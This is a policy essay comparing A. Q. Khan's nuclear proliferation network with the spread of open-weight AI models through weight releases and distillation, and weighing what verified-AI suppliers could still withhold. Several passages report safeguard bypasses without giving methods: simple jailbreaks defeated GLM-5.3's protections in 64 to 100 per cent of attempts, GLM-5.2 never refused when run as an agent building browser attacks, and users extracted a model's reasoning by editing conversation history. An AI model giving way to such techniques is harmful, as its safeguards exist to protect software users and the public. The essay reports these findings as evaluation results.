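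## The A. Q. Khan network and open-weight AI models: how each technology spreads

A technology can spread even when every member of an agreement keeps its promises, if someone outside the agreement sells it or gives it away. The best-known seller of nuclear technology was A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who supplied enrichment technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. AI developers can spread their technology more simply, and legally, by publishing a model's weights for anyone to download.

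### Khan's customers

In the early 1970s Khan worked in Amsterdam for a subcontractor of Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium. He copied its centrifuge designs and lists of suppliers, returned to Pakistan in 1975 and led the programme that enriched uranium for the country's bombs. He built a network of foreign companies to buy parts for Pakistan, and it later helped him sell to others. openDemocracy dates his first major sale to 1987, when Iranian officials met the network in a Dubai hotel room and paid about $3 million for a set of designs.

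Iran struggled to build centrifuges from them. In 1993 it went back to the network and agreed to buy machines and parts, which became the foundation of its programme at Natanz. It also had trouble with a more advanced design, the P-2. The Christian Science Monitor's *The spread of nuclear know-how* reports that Iranian officials said they could not make the steel rotors, had failed with carbon composites and had thrown the equipment away. The IAEA doubted parts of this account, but the difficulty is believable because a rotor spins so fast that a small flaw can tear it apart.

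Libya wanted the network to do the manufacturing too. It ordered a plant with 10,000 centrifuges, which RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?* estimates would have needed about a million parts. If each centrifuge did five units of separative work a year, the plant could have enriched enough uranium for about nine bombs annually. The network also flew partly enriched uranium to Libya in 2001, according to Malaysian investigators cited in *Pakistani Said to Have Given Libya Uranium* (2004), and sold Libya bomb designs. *Libyan Arms Designs Traced Back to China* (Warrick and Slevin, 2004) reported that the designs had originally come from China.

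### How the shipments gave the network away

Dawn reported that roughly half a dozen workshops made or assembled the centrifuge parts, and that the best known was in Malaysia. The CIA penetrated the Malaysian company, according to the Wilson Center's *The Black Market in Nuclear Technology*. OODA Loop reports that spy satellites followed one of the company's shipments to Dubai, where the network relabelled the parts "used machinery" and loaded them onto a German-owned ship, the BBC China. Authorities removed the cargo at the Italian port of Taranto in October 2003.

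Libya renounced its weapons programme that December. It had been talking secretly to Britain and the United States since March, so the seizure probably hastened the decision more than caused it. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004. In September, South African police raided another branch of the network and found trunks of designs from Khan's laboratory, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*. After years of buying, Libya had bomb designs, uranium and crates of parts, but it had never received the complete enrichment plant and had no working one.

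Spies could look for factories and ships, but they found them only 16 years after the first sale to Iran. The designs may also have spread further than the machines. In 2008 the IAEA reported that the network had passed much of its material to customers in electronic form, and the newspaper Dawn noted that this could give an unlimited number of people access to it.

Nuclear designs can spread as easily as software, but someone who has a design has much more left to do than someone who has an AI model. They still have to obtain the right steel, machine the parts and run thousands of centrifuges together, probably while foreign intelligence agencies are watching.

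### What a weights file contains

The weights are the numbers that a developer adjusts during training. To answer a prompt, a computer converts the text into numbers and combines them with the weights, layer after layer, until it has a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The program that does this is fairly short and usually public, so most of what the developer paid for is in the weights.

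In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the 671 billion weights of R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before answering. An analysis listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page found that R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 at one-thirtieth of the cost. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports 2.8 trillion weights for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026. At one byte each, those weights fit on a single large hard drive and take about six hours to download over a gigabit connection.

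Running the model takes more equipment, because the chips have to hold the weights in fast memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of it, so R1 needs at least nine of them and Kimi K3 at least 35. Users need fewer chips if they round the weights to fewer digits, though this somewhat reduces quality. The chips are still easier to obtain than a centrifuge plant, since anyone can rent them by the hour.

Users need little help from the developer to run an open-weight model. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI, a US government testing centre, downloaded the Chinese model from a public website and ran it on its own cloud servers. Z.ai, the developer, could not see what the testers asked or stop them.

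### Training one model on another's answers

Abilities can also spread from a model whose weights stay secret. In distillation, developers collect a strong model's answers to many questions, preferably with the reasoning written out, and train a weaker model to predict those answers token by token. The weaker model learns methods that the stronger one had to find by trial and error.

DeepSeek did this openly with its own model. It used R1 to help produce about 800,000 examples and trained six smaller open models on them. One of these, with 32 billion weights, solved 73 per cent of the problems in a difficult American school mathematics competition. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by trial and error instead solved 47 per cent.

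The examples can be cheap. At 5,000 tokens each and $10 per million tokens, 800,000 of them would cost $40,000. Copying a frontier model's full range of skills would take far more, and the copier would still need chips and a good model to start from.

American companies suspect that Chinese rivals have done the same to them. Researchers at the security firm Graphistry suggested that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of two closed American models, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not comment, and the suggestion remains unproved. In October, Anthropic reported industrial-scale distillation attempts and stopped users from editing conversation history, a technique that had helped them extract the model's reasoning, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*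 (2026).

This weakens the case for offering hosted services as a reward for restraint. A supplier that cuts off access can't take back the answers it has already given, and the recipient may have trained a model on them. Finished products carry much less of this risk. Someone might use a grid controller's outputs to help build another grid controller, but couldn't use them to train a model to write software.

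### Why a developer cannot recall a release

While a model stays on its developer's computers, the developer can watch for misuse, ban users, repair safeguards or withdraw the model. The developer permanently loses these controls when it publishes the weights, as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The United States flew centrifuge parts out of Libya after the country gave up its programme, but nobody can remove a published model from circulation in this way without knowing who has copies.

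In August 2026, Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks of security work because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company then released the weights under a licence that lets anyone modify and redistribute the model.

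The extra two weeks do not seem to have produced strong safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past them in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but CAISI had found a similar weakness in the previous version, GLM-5.2. That model refused most openly malicious requests but never refused when CAISI used it as an agent to build attacks on a browser's software.

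### How far open models trail closed ones

The usual way to measure the gap is to find when a closed model first reached an open-weight model's score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index that puts models from different years on one scale. On 3 December the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. R1 was 130 days behind at its release.

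Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, deals with this rise and fall by averaging. For each day from January to late May 2026, it took the best open model and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, its researchers recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results and counted an open model as level with an older leader if it won in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations. The average lag was four months, or six when they required the open model's estimated score to be higher than the older leader's.

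Government testers have produced similar figures. AISI compared models on short hacking tasks and on simulated company networks, and CAISI also tested mathematics, science and software engineering. In *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), Epoch gave a later estimate for hacking:

| Source | Open model | What the tests covered | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December | General ability | 3 months |
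| Epoch AI | Best available, January to May | General ability | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June | General ability | 6 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, June | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart | GLM-5.3, October | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The shorter estimates probably understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively for the public ones. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Companies that build closed models also do not always release their best ones, so open models trail the best unreleased models by more than any of these figures.

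A few months can also make a big difference. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested models on 41 known flaws in browser software. The strongest closed models ran code of their own choosing, the most serious kind of attack, in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. But Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a small company's network in one of ten attempts, which few closed models had done.

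### Verified AI against a free substitute

When a supplier cuts off a country, the country loses the difference in value between the supplier's product and the best alternative. If a hosted frontier model is worth 100 a year to a country and a free open-weight model is worth 80, losing the hosted model leaves the country 20 a year worse off. Taiwan had no free alternative when the United States threatened to cut off its reactor fuel in the 1970s.

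Free models have recently become much better alternatives to paid ones. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that Anthropic sells. That may be too generous, since Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch tried open models on its own work, they struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

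As AISI points out, open models also let users keep their data private, and the developer cannot later change the model or take it away. No supplier of hosted AI can match these advantages, so a government might prefer an open model even if it is somewhat weaker.

Under Dalrymple's trade, countries would also have to give up the free model. In his ten-year example, verified systems yield 16.9 per cent of the value of unrestricted AI. If a free agent yields 80 per cent, a country that joins loses about 63 percentage points a year while the restriction lasts. It would accept that loss only if it feared unverified agents or expected a large reward afterwards. It could also break its promise by downloading a file, without building anything.

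A halt by the closed companies alone would make the problem worse. Open models trail because the closed ones keep improving, so open developers might catch up within months of a halt. The agreement would have to stop new open releases too. That would be hard but not hopeless, because the best open models come from a few companies in China and the United States. But people would still have the models they had already downloaded, and those models would fall no further behind the best closed ones, which would have stopped improving.

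The US government has shown little interest in stopping the release of open models. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) report in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that a White House plan for voluntary vetting of advanced models would exempt lower-cost open ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which favours open models, says the government debated a ban and decided against it.

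### What a supplier could still withhold

A supplier could offer systems so new that nobody has published an equivalent. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states should guard the weights of the most advanced models much as they guard other sensitive information. Even a short lead can be valuable. Anthropic at first gave its Mythos Preview model only to trusted defenders. According to Fasano and colleagues, those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software in the about five months before GLM-5.3 made comparable abilities available to everyone.

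This works for a supplier that keeps building better models, as O'Keefe's and Amodei's plans would allow, but not for one that has promised to stop building unverified agents, because its lead would last only until others caught up.

Chips are harder to replace than models. Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity (Krywko, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models*). Since 2022, about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A country with a model's weights but few chips could not offer a good AI doctor to its whole population.

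Harmful uses may need far fewer chips than beneficial ones. In a controlled test by Epoch, GLM-5.3 analyzed security fixes that had not yet reached Firefox users and developed attacks on the flaws those fixes repaired. The attacks worked on six versions of the browser and cost about $1,000 each.

Safety guarantees are the most durable thing a supplier could sell, at least where failure is expensive. If a free grid controller has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a £10 billion blackout, the expected loss is £100 million a year. A verified controller that cut the risk to 1 in 10,000 would reduce that loss to £1 million, so it would be worth up to £99 million a year more than the free one. Few people would pay much for a similar guarantee on an AI that drafts emails.

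Free agents even make some guarantees more valuable. If attackers can exploit a flaw before users get the fix, software that provably lacks that kind of flaw is worth more than software whose owner promises to fix flaws quickly.

The supplier may not keep this market to itself, though. A proof checker accepts any valid proof, whoever found it, so a country could use an open-weight model to search for proofs and public tools to check them. Judging by Epoch's trials, today's open models would need a lot of expert help. If they improve, the country could build its own verified grid controller without sending its grid plans to a foreign supplier.
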